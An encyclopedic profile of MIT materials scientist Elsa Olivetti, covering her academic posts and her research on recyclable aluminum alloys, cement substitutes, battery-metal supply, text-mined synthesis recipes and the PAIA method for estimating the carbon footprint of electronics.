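# Elsa Olivetti: career, materials research and work on the environmental footprint of computing

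## Who is Elsa Olivetti, and what posts have they held at MIT?

Elsa Olivetti is a materials scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies how much materials cost and how much environmental damage they cause, and looks for ways to reduce both. Olivetti is the Jerry McAfee (1940) Professor in Engineering and a member of the Department of Materials Science and Engineering (DMSE). Olivetti's research covers recycling, battery metals, software that searches scientific papers for ways to make new materials, and the carbon footprint of electronics.

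Reporters also quote Olivetti on the climate impact of generative AI, software that produces text or images on request. Olivetti doesn't build AI systems, but data centers contain a great deal of copper, steel and concrete, and Olivetti was estimating the emissions behind computers more than a decade before ChatGPT came out. In April 2024, the MIT Climate and Sustainability Consortium (MCSC) published a paper on the climate implications of generative AI with Olivetti as senior author. Olivetti was then co-director of the consortium, a partnership of MIT and companies. The MCSC's *2025 Impact Report* also lists a project led by Olivetti to track the materials in the world's data centers.

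Olivetti's field is industrial ecology, the study of how materials and energy flow through industry and the economy. One of its main tools is life cycle assessment (LCA), an accounting of a product's environmental impacts from raw material extraction through manufacture and use to disposal. The carbon footprint is the part of that account that counts greenhouse gases, expressed as an equivalent mass of carbon dioxide. For a computer or a data center it helps to split the footprint in two: embodied emissions come from making the thing, including its materials, and operational emissions come from running it, mostly from its electricity. (A laptop that nobody ever switches on still has embodied emissions.)

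### Education and academic career

Olivetti earned a bachelor's degree in engineering science from the University of Virginia in 2000 and a doctorate in materials science and engineering from MIT in 2007, according to MIT DMSE's profile, *Elsa A. Olivetti*. Olivetti's interest in whole systems of production began before MIT. In *Merging science and systems thinking to make materials more sustainable*, a November 2023 profile by MIT News, Olivetti recalled undergraduate classes that linked materials science to design for the environment, and said that MIT appealed as a place to "ground that in lab-based research."

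Olivetti's doctorate was lab-based. In *Composite cathodes for lithium rechargeable batteries*, Olivetti (2007) set out to make a battery electrode whose fine structure assembles itself. Donald Sadoway and Anne Mayes supervised the work. A lithium-ion battery runs by passing lithium ions between two electrodes through an electrolyte. The ions move slowly inside the solid material of the cathode, the positive electrode. Making the solid parts very small gives the ions more surface to react with and less distance to cover.

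To get parts that small, Olivetti started from two copolymers, plastics whose molecules join two kinds of chain that don't mix. The chains separate into a regular pattern of alternating regions. The pattern repeated about every 35 nanometers (billionths of a meter) in one copolymer and about every 17 in the other. One set of regions conducts lithium ions, and Olivetti grew vanadium oxide, which stores lithium, only inside those regions. The films were flexible and could stand on their own, and vanadium oxide made up as much as 34% of the weight in the better case. X-ray scattering and electron microscopy confirmed that the oxide had grown in the intended regions.

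The films had mixed success in batteries. Olivetti added carbon black to carry electrons and paired the film with a lithium foil electrode and a solid polymer electrolyte. The cell reversibly stored a modest amount of charge, about 40 milliamp-hours per gram, and tests with different electrolyte thicknesses showed that the solid electrolyte was limiting its performance. With a liquid electrolyte, the structured cathode stored more at high currents than a conventional cathode of similar vanadium oxide without the polymer. Olivetti then removed the polymer with heat. The oxide kept its shape, and with fresh carbon and binder it still performed better at high current than ordinary vanadium oxide, which suggests that the fine structure accounted for much of the improvement.

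Olivetti stayed at MIT for postdoctoral research and was a research scientist at its Materials Systems Laboratory from 2009 to 2013, according to the MIT Climate and Sustainability Consortium's biography, *Elsa Olivetti*. In those years Olivetti developed quicker ways to estimate the carbon footprint of electronics, the line of work behind PAIA (the Product Attribute to Impact Algorithm), which estimates a product's footprint from a few of its features.

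Olivetti joined the MIT faculty as an assistant professor in 2014. MIT DMSE's *DMSE promotes Rafael Gómez-Bombarelli and Elsa Olivetti* dates Olivetti's tenure to 2020, while MIT News dates it to 2022. MIT Climate's *Elsa Olivetti wins 2021 MIT Bose Award for Excellence in Teaching* (2021) lists Olivetti as "Associate Professor", but this doesn't settle the date because MIT also appoints associate professors without tenure, as it did with Gómez-Bombarelli.

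Olivetti appears to have been promoted to full professor in 2023, since the department's announcement mentions a colleague's 2023 fellowship as recent news. In the announcement, department head Jeffrey Grossman, who had been a director of the MCSC alongside Olivetti, called Olivetti's work "world-renowned." Most published profiles of Olivetti come from MIT, and ties like this are a reason to discount their praise somewhat.

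### Leadership posts, 2021 to 2024

The MCSC began in January 2021, with Olivetti and Grossman as co-directors. In September 2023, the environmental engineer Desirée Plata replaced Grossman, and Olivetti stayed on (MIT School of Engineering, 2023). The job was largely to match member companies with MIT researchers. The companies bring problems they share, such as how to run long-haul trucks on something other than diesel, and the researchers work on them with consortium funding and regular feedback from the companies. The consortium also pays for postdoctoral researchers, called Impact Fellows, and runs an undergraduate research program.

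By September 2023 the MIT Climate and Sustainability Consortium had 18 member companies and had given seed money to 20 research projects, according to MIT DMSE's *Elsa Olivetti appointed associate dean of engineering*. Members had sponsored more than 40 projects, according to the consortium's report for 2025. Executives from 14 companies, including Apple, Cargill, PepsiCo and Verizon, sat on its industry advisory board that year.

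Amazon and IBM, which both sell AI services, were on the board too. So companies with a stake in generative AI help fund the organization that published Olivetti's paper about it. The paper still criticizes the industry, arguing that enthusiasm for the technology has led to neglect of its drawbacks. In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, the consortium held a workshop on the climate implications of computing with the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and MIT's college of computing.

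Olivetti also sat on the Climate Nucleus, the faculty committee that carries out MIT's climate plan, *Fast Forward*. President L. Rafael Reif's administration announced the plan in 2021.

Olivetti became associate dean of the School of Engineering on September 1, 2023. According to MIT DMSE, the role covered the school's climate and sustainability efforts, its diversity, equity and inclusion programs, help with faculty promotions, and support for students and faculty with fellowships and awards. Indian Diaspora's *Hamsa Balakrishnan appointed Associate Dean of MIT School of Engineering* reported that Balakrishnan, an aeronautics professor, would take over in August 2024 and that Olivetti would stay until the end of that month.

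Olivetti left the deanship for the Climate Project at MIT, an institute-wide research effort that MIT's president, Sally Kornbluth, introduced in February 2024. The project grew out of *Fast Forward*. Richard Lester, then a vice provost, proposed the new approach after consulting more than 150 experts, according to the student newspaper The Tech (2024). MIT pledged an initial $75 million, including $25 million from its business school for a climate policy center.

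The first design of the Climate Project at MIT had six missions, which MIT described as problem-solving communities that would draw on the whole institute. In July 2024, MIT appointed Olivetti to direct the mission on decarbonizing energy and industry. It covered the electric power grid and the move to low emissions in transportation, heavy production, manufacturing and computing, according to MIT News' *Mission directors announced for the Climate Project at MIT*.

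The directors were to find gaps in the world's response to climate change that MIT could help fill, and then start research projects to do so. At the launch event, which MIT DMSE's *Liftoff* covered, Olivetti spoke of "a tremendous amount of urgency." Another director, the ocean scientist Andrew Babbin, said the reason for this design was that typical small research projects are mostly too slow to fill such gaps.

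### Posts in late 2026

Olivetti is still the Jerry McAfee Professor, but is now strategic advisor at the MIT Climate and Sustainability Consortium (MCSC) and no longer co-director. The department's profile has the older title, but the consortium's own list as of December 2026, MIT Climate and Sustainability Consortium's *People*, shows Plata as sole director and Olivetti as advisor. The change goes back to 2024, when the MIT Climate and Sustainability Consortium's *Impact Report 2024* (2024) listed Olivetti as strategic advisor, next to a note on the new role at the Climate Project. The department's profile also lists Olivetti as a member of the Climate Nucleus, but it is at least two years out of date on the MCSC, so it is weak evidence that Olivetti still sits on that committee.

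The Climate Project post has also changed, though the change is less well documented. MIT News still called Olivetti a mission director in December 2025. A month later, MIT (2026) described the project as having three parts, "faculty leadership," Frontier Projects and a headquarters, with only the faculty leadership in place of the missions. The project's first round of grants followed the same scheme. Climate Project at MIT's *Announcing the Climate Project Grant Recipients* sorts most of the 21 awards, worth over $3.5 million in all, under three "frontiers": coastal resilience, ports and shipping, and data centers.

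By November 2026, the Climate Project at MIT's *Directory* listed no mission directors. It named four other people as faculty directors and listed Olivetti among five "core faculty," as lead for critical minerals and mining. (Critical materials, or minerals, are ones that an important technology needs and whose supply could be disrupted.) MIT appears to have dropped the missions around the start of 2026, and Olivetti's directorship with them, although the biography at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *Elsa Olivetti* still gives the title. The Climate Project's lead on data centers is Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer. Olivetti, whom reporters call about AI's footprint, works on data-center materials through the MCSC.

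The mining role fits with another post. Olivetti and the economist Christopher Knittel are faculty co-directors of the Minerals Stewardship Consortium, which held its launch event in September 2025. Its first members are three of the world's largest mining companies, Vale, BHP and Rio Tinto. According to MIT News' *Introducing the Minerals Stewardship Consortium at MIT*, the research has four strands:

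- software for planning and running mines under uncertainty
- ways to bring community knowledge and environmental impact into decisions about mines
- remote sensing of ecological damage around mining sites
- economic models of mineral supply and demand that include political and environmental risk

MIT and the companies developed these strands together through workshops and site visits. As in the MCSC, the companies helped choose the research questions.

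Olivetti also has smaller roles. The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab lists Olivetti as MIT's lead investigator for REMADE, an institute that works to reduce the energy use and emissions from making materials. The MIT Center for Sustainability Science and Strategy lists Olivetti as an affiliate and as one of the faculty on a project about a fair and competitive energy transition in steel, critical minerals and the electric grid.

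### Teaching and honors

Olivetti reworked the department's undergraduate curriculum and started a class called Industrial Ecology of Materials (3.081), which teaches the field's accounting methods to students who might otherwise learn only how to make and test materials. Olivetti also developed a course for the MCSC's undergraduate scholars and was a founding lead of the advanced materials strand in New Engineering Education Transformation, an MIT program that reorganizes engineering teaching around projects.

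Much of Olivetti's other teaching brings in people from outside the university. Olivetti started a seminar series in which undergraduates meet people who work in manufacturing, 3D printing and environmental consulting. In the last half hour of some research group meetings, speakers from national laboratories, startups and larger companies talk about careers after a doctorate. Olivetti is also one of four teachers of a more recent class, Green Steel, Green Jobs. The Living Climate Futures Lab, which promotes work between the humanities and the sciences at MIT, lists the class among its experiential learning courses.

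MIT's biographies of Olivetti list seven honors, five of them from MIT itself. The other two are for early-career faculty. The National Science Foundation's CAREER award (2018) is a research grant for junior faculty who combine research with teaching. The Early Career Faculty Fellowship from the Minerals, Metals and Materials Society, or TMS (2019), recognizes assistant professors for their contributions to their university and their potential to contribute to the society's field.

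Four of the MIT awards are for work with students. The Murman award (2017) is for undergraduate advising, and the McDonald award (2023) is for mentoring and advising. The Bose award (2021) is the School of Engineering's prize for teaching, and the MacVicar Faculty Fellowship (2021) is a ten-year appointment for outstanding undergraduate teaching. The Paul Gray award (2020) is for public service.

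## What has Olivetti's research on materials found?

Olivetti tries to estimate a material's cost and environmental harm before anyone makes it in bulk. Switching to another material is cheap early on but expensive once a company has built a factory around the first. At that early stage, there is often little data on the energy a new material will need, the waste it will leave or whether there is enough of its ingredients. Olivetti told MIT News that the aim is to design materials while "thinking about their implications as early as possible." Olivetti's group does this by building computer models of recycling, metal markets and chemical recipes.

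### Recycled aluminum and waste in concrete

Manufacturers sell most aluminum as alloys, with small amounts of silicon, magnesium, copper or other elements added. Each alloy has strict limits on what else it may contain. Factory offcuts are easy to recycle because the factory knows which alloy they are. Old cars and demolished buildings yield a mixture of alloys with bits of steel and other metals attached. This old scrap has been more plentiful than factory scrap since 1990, according to *Motivation and Metallurgical Fundamentals of Scrap-Based Aluminum Alloys*.

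Iron is the most common contaminant, and it forms brittle compounds with aluminum. Remelting doesn't remove it because aluminum reacts with oxygen more readily than iron or copper does, so burning off the impurities would burn the aluminum first. Impurities can therefore build up each time the metal is recycled. Recyclers mostly cope by diluting the scrap with new aluminum, which takes far more energy to make, or by turning the scrap into castings that tolerate impurities.

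Another option is to change the alloy to suit the scrap. In *Data-Driven Design of Recycling-Friendly Aluminium Alloys*, a doctoral thesis that Olivetti supervised, Montanelli calls the mismatch between the composition of scrap and that of alloys the main barrier to using more scrap. The idea is to start from the scrap's composition and look for a similar one that still performs well. Testing every possible composition is impractical because, with eight added elements, each making up 0 to 10% of the metal, a full survey could take 100 million alloys.

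The group therefore uses software to search for alloy blends. Ahrens (2022) worked on a blending model in *Informing Data-Driven Recyclable Aluminum Design with Phase Constraints*, an undergraduate thesis under Olivetti. The model uses Bayesian optimization, which chooses each new candidate based on the results so far. The search needs limits on the alloy's composition or on its phases, the distinct crystal structures that form inside the metal. Without these limits, the software could choose a blend that is cheap and high in scrap but too brittle to use. Olivetti also works with aluminum companies on alloys that can contain more scrap.

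The group has also looked for ways to use other industries' waste, mainly in concrete. Cement, the powder that binds concrete, causes about 8% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, according to *Using AI to hunt for greener concrete* (2025). Builders already replace some of it with fly ash from coal power stations and slag from metal smelting, but heise online's *MIT: Artificial intelligence finds cement substitutes* reported that demand for both now exceeds supply. Olivetti's group and the MIT Concrete Sustainability Hub therefore searched for other substitutes. Postdoctoral researcher Soroush Mahjoubi led the project, and Olivetti was senior author.

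A good cement substitute balances two properties. It should be hydraulic, meaning it sets when mixed with water, and pozzolanic, meaning it keeps reacting with the products of ordinary cement and strengthens the concrete over time. The team used a system built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to extract the chemical compositions of more than 14,000 materials from 88,000 published papers, according to Vote Earth Now's *AI just found the best ingredients for green concrete*. A model then used each material's physical and chemical properties to estimate how well it could replace cement.

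The team sorted the candidates into 19 types, including mine tailings, waste glass, and ash from rice husks, sugarcane, wood and household rubbish. The team also found 25 kinds of natural rock that might work. Mahjoubi was especially interested in ceramics and told Laurent (2025), in *AI stirs up the recipe for concrete in MIT study*, that old tiles, bricks and pottery "may have high reactivity."

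The shortlist is useful, and nobody could have compiled it by hand from 88,000 papers. But a material that reacts well won't necessarily make good concrete. A builder also needs to know how strong the mix will be, how long it will last, whether it leaches anything harmful and whether it will be consistent from one truckload to the next. Olivetti told MIT Climate that the group combines what it finds in papers with data from companies, simulations and experiments to design whole concrete mixtures.

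### Could battery metals run short?

Recycling can do less for electric cars in the short run, because most of the metal in their batteries is still in use. Olivetti, whose doctorate was on battery cathodes, made this point with Ceder and other colleagues in *Lithium-Ion Battery Supply Chain Considerations* (2017), a study of whether a shortage of raw materials would hold back lithium-ion batteries before 2025. They compared the amount of metal batteries would need with the amount mines were likely to produce.

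They started with the amount of metal in each kind of battery. A common cathode for electric cars contains nickel, manganese and cobalt, and makers vary the proportions. The cathode needs 0.394 kilograms of cobalt for each kilowatt-hour of storage when the three metals are in equal parts, but only 0.094 when there are eight parts nickel to one part each of the others. A large car battery of 75 kilowatt-hours would contain about 30 kilograms of cobalt with the equal mix and 7 with the high-nickel one.

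They then estimated world demand for batteries in 2025. In the low scenario, the market for electric cars would grow 36% a year. In the high scenario, 10 million fully electric cars would be sold in 2025, each with a 75 kilowatt-hour battery. Including phones, laptops, grid storage and drones, they estimated that demand for cobalt would be between 136,000 and 330,000 tonnes, compared with 50,000 in 2016.

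They estimated supply by adding up the expansions that mining and refining companies had announced, which gave 180,000 tonnes of cobalt in 2025. A more optimistic projection gave 290,000 tonnes. Supply would therefore meet demand in the low scenario but fall short in the high one, even if mining grew fast. The comparison was slightly optimistic because it compared the whole supply with demand from batteries alone, and jet engines and cutting tools need cobalt too.

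Cobalt stood out for two other reasons. Only 6% came from mines where it was the main product, and the rest was mostly a by-product of nickel and copper, so nickel miners wouldn't necessarily produce more just because carmakers wanted more cobalt. The Democratic Republic of the Congo also mined more than half of the world's cobalt, so trouble there could disrupt the market, as it did in the 1970s when political unrest halted exports and prices soared.

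The team was less worried about the other metals. Lithium was plentiful in the ground, though producers might not be able to expand fast enough. Nickel and manganese came from many countries, and steelmaking used far more of both than batteries did.

#### What happened by 2025

Electric car sales exceeded the high scenario, but the world didn't run out of cobalt. Sales topped 20 million in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026), although that figure includes plug-in hybrids. Electric vehicles used 113,000 tonnes of cobalt and portable electronics used 93,000, according to the *Cobalt Market Report 2025* (2026), an annual review by the Cobalt Institute, an industry body. The institute estimated that the world mined 270,000 tonnes of cobalt, while Ewing (2026), in *Cobalt*, a summary for the US Geological Survey, put the total at 310,000.

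| | 2017 projection for 2025 | Outcome in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Electric cars sold | 10 million, fully electric (high scenario) | Over 20 million, including plug-in hybrids (IEA) |
| Battery capacity in electric vehicles | 750 gigawatt-hours (high scenario) | 1,200 gigawatt-hours (IEA) |
| Cobalt per kilowatt-hour in electric vehicles | about 0.26 kg | about 0.09 kg |
| Cobalt for batteries | 136,000 to 330,000 tonnes | about 206,000 tonnes for vehicles and portable electronics (Cobalt Institute) |
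| Cobalt mined | 180,000 to 290,000 tonnes | 270,000 tonnes (Cobalt Institute) or 310,000 (Ewing) |

Total cobalt demand was within the projected range, but partly because two errors canceled out. The team underestimated battery production and overestimated how much cobalt each battery would contain. They left out lithium iron phosphate batteries, which contain no cobalt or nickel, because they expected Chinese carmakers to switch to batteries that store more energy. By 2025, lithium iron phosphate made up over 55% of the world's electric vehicle batteries. The team also doubted that the cathode with eight parts nickel would catch on by 2025, but high-nickel cathodes are now common. (The table's figures per kilowatt-hour come from dividing cobalt by battery capacity.)

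Their worry about the Congo held up much better. By early 2025, oversupply had driven cobalt prices to historic lows. The Congolese government, which taxes cobalt exports according to their price, banned them in February to push prices up. In October it replaced the ban with quotas of up to 96,600 tonnes a year for 2026 and 2027, less than half the 230,000 tonnes that Ewing estimates the country mined in 2025. The price of cobalt hydroxide, the Congo's main cobalt export, rose by more than 300% during 2025. Mines are now cutting back, and the Cobalt Institute's *Biannual Cobalt Market report H1 2026* (2026) estimated that world output would fall from 267,000 tonnes in 2025 to 225,000 in 2026.

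A cobalt shock did occur, but a government's decision caused it rather than a lack of ore, and carmakers got through it fairly easily. The IEA found that cobalt prices now affect the cost of electric car batteries far less than they used to, because most of these batteries contain little or no cobalt.

Olivetti and colleagues warned in 2017 that their analysis was "relatively static." It could not represent how miners and battery makers respond to price changes. Olivetti's later work on supply disruptions tries to include these responses. Olivetti's brief for a US project on critical technologies, *Opportunities for Battery Material Supply Chain Resilience and Sources of Vulnerabilities*, describes a model with supply and demand curves for each metal. The researchers remove some supply, find the new price, and estimate its effect on battery costs and then on car sales. The brief concludes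 that cobalt could have the greatest price spikes but that battery makers can switch away from it, which fits what happened in 2025.

### The trouble with nickel

High-nickel cathodes use less cobalt but more nickel, and nickel has turned out to be a bigger problem than the 2017 study suggested. The study found no supply concern because even in its high scenario, batteries needed only 500,000 tonnes, or 22% of the nickel mined worldwide in 2015. But Bhuwalka and Olivetti (2024) report in *Nickel Market Dynamics and the Security of the Battery Supply Chain* that by 2023 half of the world's mined nickel came from Indonesia. Most of Indonesia's battery-grade nickel came from companies with majority Chinese ownership.

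Nickel is not in short supply. Indonesia expanded production so fast that the price fell from $48,000 a tonne in March 2022 to $16,000 two years later, and mines in Australia began to close. The problem is that Indonesia's production methods emit more carbon dioxide. Smelting nickel from sulfide ores, the traditional source for batteries, emits about 10 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of nickel. Indonesia has a different ore, laterite. Leaching nickel from laterite with acid emits about 20 tonnes, and smelting the ore in coal-powered furnaces and then refining the nickel for batteries emits about 70.

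A car's 75 kilowatt-hour battery with a high-nickel cathode contains about 56 kilograms of nickel. That nickel alone would add about 0.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide to the car's footprint if it came from sulfide ore, and nearly 4 tonnes if it came from smelted laterite. These estimates combine the metal content from the 2017 study with the emissions from the 2024 memo. Unfortunately, smelting laterite is also the quickest way to expand supply. Indonesia already has the furnaces, which supply stainless steel makers, and a company only has to add a converter. A converter costs about $30 million, or $100 million with equipment to capture sulfur dioxide, and low nickel prices make the extra $70 million hard to fund.

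Olivetti told Chandler (2024), in *3 Questions*, that some newer processing routes could double the carbon footprint of nickel-rich batteries compared with the current average. She also pointed to the damage from mining, which clears forests, displaces communities and can contaminate soil and water.

Ravi, Bhuwalka and colleagues (2024), in *Clean energy demand must secure sustainable nickel supply*, a paper with Olivetti as last author, propose "discerning demand" as a remedy. Buyers would favor nickel from cleaner producers, and common standards would let them tell which producers those are. There is some precedent, since Apple, Audi and BMW asked for "green aluminum" and Chinese smelters began to seek certification. But somebody has to pay for it. Bhuwalka and Olivetti accept this, and suggest higher prices for clean nickel, long-term purchase contracts or investment by carmakers. I​t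 will be a hard sell while iron phosphate batteries, which need no nickel at all, cost over 40% less per kilowatt-hour than nickel-based ones. (Part of that gap arises because many iron phosphate batteries go into grid storage, where weight and size matter less.)

### Learning recipes from published papers

A cleaner or more plentiful substitute is no use until somebody knows how to make it. Computer searches have turned up millions of materials that ought to be stable, but a search of that kind gives a structure and no recipe. Chemists find the recipe mostly by experience and trial and error, and they have described the results in a huge number of papers. Olivetti's group was among the early ones to collect these recipes with software. The process goes roughly like this:

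1. Researchers get permission from publishers to download papers in bulk, and a program strips out the web formatting to leave plain text.
2. A classifier, trained on examples that people have labeled, picks out the paragraphs that describe how the authors made something.
3. Another model tags the words in those paragraphs as ingredients, products, amounts, temperatures, times or actions such as "stir" and "heat."
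4. Software links the tags, so that 500 degrees goes with the right heating step, and stores each recipe in a database.
5. Researchers train a model on the database to predict how to make a material that isn't in it.

The group published a general version of this in 2017, applied it to zeolites in 2019 and used it to plan syntheses of other inorganic materials in 2020. Other groups have built on the work. In *Similarity of Precursors in Solid-state Synthesis as Text-Mined from Scientific Literature* (2020), Gerbrand Ceder's group at Berkeley thanked Olivetti and three colleagues for help obtaining papers and writing the program that reads them. More recently, researchers have used general-purpose language models for much of the reading. *Flexible, Model-Agnostic Method for Materials Data Extraction from Text* (2023) does this and cites several papers by Olivetti's group, and the 2025 cement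 study used a similar approach.

A database like this has the same gaps as the papers it was built from. Chemists leave out steps that seem obvious to them, and they seldom publish recipes that failed. A model trained on the database therefore learns mostly from recipes that worked.

#### Zeolites

The group has taken the last step furthest with zeolites, porous crystals that industry uses as catalysts and to trap particular molecules. Chemists often make zeolites by heating a gel of silicon and aluminum compounds with an organic molecule called a template. The crystal grows around the template, whose shape determines the shape of the pores. Chemists used to find templates by trial and error, which covered only a small fraction of the possibilities. Olivetti and Rafael Gómez-Bombarelli, a department colleague, worked on a study that used large numbers of simulations to choose templates. MIT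 DMSE lists the study as a key publication.

Even with the right template, a chemist has to choose the proportions of the gel, the temperature and the time. *DiffSyn* (Pan, Kwon and colleagues, 2025), which Olivetti and Gómez-Bombarelli co-wrote, presents a model that suggests them. The team trained it on 23,961 recipes from 50 years of papers, covering 233 zeolite structures and 921 templates. The paper appeared in Nature Computational Science, and MIT announced it in February 2026.

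DiffSyn is a diffusion model, the same kind of AI as many image generators. During training, the team added random noise to the numbers in real recipes, a little at a time, and trained a neural network to remove it. To generate a new recipe, they give the network the zeolite they want and the template, and it starts from pure noise and removes the noise. In about a tenth of the training examples, they hid the zeolite and template so that the network also learned what recipes look like in general. When generating a recipe, the software makes one estimate with the zeolite and template and another without them, then pushes the result toward the first and away from the second.

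DiffSyn's main advantage over older methods is that it suggests many recipes for the same zeolite. Chemists can often make a zeolite in different ways, such as quickly at a high temperature or slowly at a low one. A model that gives a single answer tends to average these recipes, and the average of two good recipes may be a bad one. For each zeolite and template pair kept out of training, the team generated 1,000 recipes and compared them with the published ones. By their main measure, DiffSyn's recipes were over 25% closer to the published ones than those of the next best model. Its predictions of crystallization time were weaker. The team suspects this is because chemists like round numbers, so the times in papers partly reflect habit.

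Then they tried it in the laboratory, aiming to make a known zeolite structure called UFI with a template that nobody had reported using for it. The team made UFI four times, and X-ray measurements confirmed the structure. The crystals had 19 silicon atoms for every aluminum atom, the highest ratio recorded for UFI. A high ratio usually means that a zeolite withstands heat better. MIT DMSE's *How generative AI can help scientists synthesize complex materials* said that the material "showed improved thermal stability", but the paper says only that the team expects this from the ratio.

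The chemists also contributed a good deal. Most of the temperatures DiffSyn generated were between 100 and 150°C. The team chose 175°C, one of the less common outputs, because they knew that heat speeds up crystallization and that a competing zeolite tends to form below about 170°C. They also added seed crystals of UFI to the mixture, a step DiffSyn doesn't cover. They didn't test whether recipes very different from DiffSyn's would fail, so it is hard to say how much of the success was due to the model.

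DiffSyn could still save a lot of time, since a single zeolite experiment can take weeks and the model can suggest 1,000 recipes in under a minute. The team thinks the method would work for other materials, such as metal-organic frameworks, another family of porous crystals. Elton Pan, the lead author, told MIT DMSE that the bottleneck now is finding good enough data to train on.

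## How did Olivetti come to measure the footprint of computers?

Good data was just as scarce when Olivetti started working on the carbon footprint of computers at the Materials Systems Laboratory in 2009. Customers wanted footprints that computer makers struggled to supply. An analyst doing a full life cycle assessment has to trace every part back through its suppliers to the raw materials. Computer makers replace their models quickly, and Olivetti said in a podcast interview with Intel that by the end of such a study "the product will have already evolved."

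MIT launched PAIA that year, according to Sustainable Brands' *PAIA*, and developed it with companies including Cisco, IBM, Dell and Lenovo. Olivetti and Randolph Kirchain, an MIT colleague, described the method in a 2012 paper. They wanted a quick estimate with a known margin of error rather than an exact figure for each product. The estimate only had to be good enough for the decision at hand, such as which part of a laptop to work on first.

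### Starting with rough data

The method relies on probabilistic underspecification, which means starting with coarse data and refining only what matters to the result. Suppose an analyst doesn't know which alloy a supplier used for a bracket. The analyst can enter it as "metal", with a range of emissions wide enough to cover steel, aluminum and other metals. That entry can stay as it is unless the bracket turns out to matter, in which case the analyst narrows the range by finding out which metal it is, then which alloy.

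In an MIT master's thesis supervised by Kirchain and Joel Clark, Patanavanich (2011) tested the idea on the materials in several products. The thesis compared products that differed in how evenly their weight was spread across their parts, because a heavy part is often a big source of emissions. In every case, far fewer parts needed a detailed description, and the estimates remained fairly reliable. Weight is a poor guide to a laptop's emissions, though, because its chips weigh little but take a lot of energy to make.

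To build a PAIA tool for a type of product, such as laptops, researchers do roughly the following:

1. They divide the product into components and give each one a range of possible emissions.
2. They work out which components contribute most to the total and to its uncertainty.
3. They collect better data on those components, mostly from suppliers, and leave the others rough.
4. They use statistics to relate emissions to features that a manufacturer can easily look up, such as screen size.

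A company that uses the tool only has to enter the features, where it makes the product and where customers will use it. The tool fills in the likely materials and manufacturing steps and gives an estimate with a margin of error.

An example with invented figures shows why it makes sense to refine only some of the data. Suppose the emissions from making a laptop are 100 ± 40 kilograms for the chips, 60 ± 20 for the display and 40 ± 5 for everything else. The total is 200 kilograms. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, so the uncertainty of the total is √(40² + 20² + 5²) = 45 kilograms rather than the sum of the three uncertainties, 65. The table shows the effect of halving the uncertainty of one component.

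| Component | Emissions (kg) | Uncertainty of the total after halving this component's |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100 ± 40 | ± 29 |
| Display | 60 ± 20 | ± 42 |
| Everything else | 40 ± 5 | ± 45 |

Better data on chips helps a great deal, but better data on the screws and casing isn't worth collecting, even though "everything else" makes up a fifth of the footprint. Real errors aren't always independent. For example, if the chips and the display come from the same country and the analyst has the wrong figure for its electricity, both estimates will be off in the same direction.

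In real products, an even smaller share of the parameters can account for most of the uncertainty. *Carbon Footprinting of Electronics*, a memo from the Olivetti Group at MIT, examines a typical microprocessor made in 2013. The first estimate of its footprint was uncertain by 100%, but the group found that pinning down just 3 of the 150 production parameters would reduce this to 10%.

The method saves less work when many parts contribute substantially to the impact. *Streamlining the Life Cycle Assessment of Buildings* (Tecchio, Gregory and colleagues, 2019), which Olivetti co-wrote, applied it to houses and apartment buildings and found that 40% to 46% of the listed components were needed to account for three-quarters of the environmental impact. Other researchers have since used the approach, and *A Proxy Method to Bridge LCA Data Gaps* describes it as an established way to fill in missing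 data, in that case for specialty chemicals.

### What the footprints showed

Olivetti told Intel that the display and the integrated circuits, or chips, matter most to a laptop's footprint. Chip factories use a lot of electricity and also release greenhouse gases directly, from the chemicals they use and the fuel they burn. Electricity was the largest source of emissions for the 2013 microprocessor, followed by direct emissions. A factory that switches to clean power still has those direct emissions.

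Manufacture and use are the two stages with the largest emissions, and Olivetti said the first thing to find out about a product is which of the two is larger. Reducing emissions from one stage can increase emissions from the other. A more specialized chip may use less electricity but cause more emissions during manufacture. Keeping a computer for longer spreads the emissions from making it over more years, but the owner misses out on the efficiency of newer models.

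### Who uses PAIA?

About 15 electronics companies belonged to the PAIA consortium at the time of the interview. PAIA has tools for laptops, desktops, displays, servers, storage and network equipment. MIT worked with the consulting firm Quantis to turn the method into a product, and has managed it alone since 2023, according to Quantis' *PAIA*. Olivetti was director of PAIA in August 2024, according to its *News & Events*.

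Dell and Lenovo have used PAIA to publish the footprints of their products, and HP has used it to report emissions from its supply chain. Dell now uses its own calculator for most laptops and desktops, and PAIA for servers, other data center equipment and some consumer products, according to Dell's *Understanding the uses and limitations of PAIA, a streamlined LCA methodology* (2026). PAIA gives Dell's PowerEdge R570 server a lifetime footprint of 1,247 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent, with a standard deviation of 101 kilograms.

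### Why PAIA can't say which laptop is greener

Dell warns against using these figures to choose between brands, because companies make different assumptions. Dell assumes that a server lasts four years, so a rival that assumed five would count 25% more electricity for an identical machine, and the margin of error wouldn't reveal the difference.

In February 2011, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed considering PAIA's results for laptops in the next version of its computer standard for Energy Star, its label for products that use little electricity. The agency was concerned that a label based only on electricity use could go to a laptop that saves a little power but causes far more emissions when it is made.

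The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group, objected. In a memo to the agency that April, Salaets (2011), in *EPA's Proposal to Expand ENERGY STAR® Program Requirements*, wrote that the industry supported PAIA, and even sponsored it, for finding the biggest sources of emissions in the supply chain. But it opposed using PAIA to set Energy Star criteria or compare products, for several reasons:

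- Much of the data was generic and possibly out of date, and only some suppliers had answered the questionnaires.
- Two laptops with similar features would get similar footprints, even if one maker's factories were much cleaner.
- No international standards body had certified the method, so it would be hard to verify a manufacturer's results.
- Environmental labels that covered more than energy already existed, and another would confuse buyers.

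ITI's members had an interest in the outcome because the label would have rated their products, but the technical objections were sound. Olivetti's group warns in its own memo that differences between products may be insignificant once the error bars are included. For example, a rival to the invented laptop above, at 230 kilograms with the same uncertainty, would look worse by 30 kilograms, but the uncertainty of that difference would be 64 kilograms if the errors were independent.

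Salaets expected it to take at least two generations of chip technology, or three to four years, to get enough data to tell products apart. Fifteen years later, Dell still advises against comparing products from different manufacturers. Such comparisons are difficult partly because there are no common rules. Olivetti told Intel that no global body sets the assumptions for each type of product and that the existing standards are too vague for comparisons.

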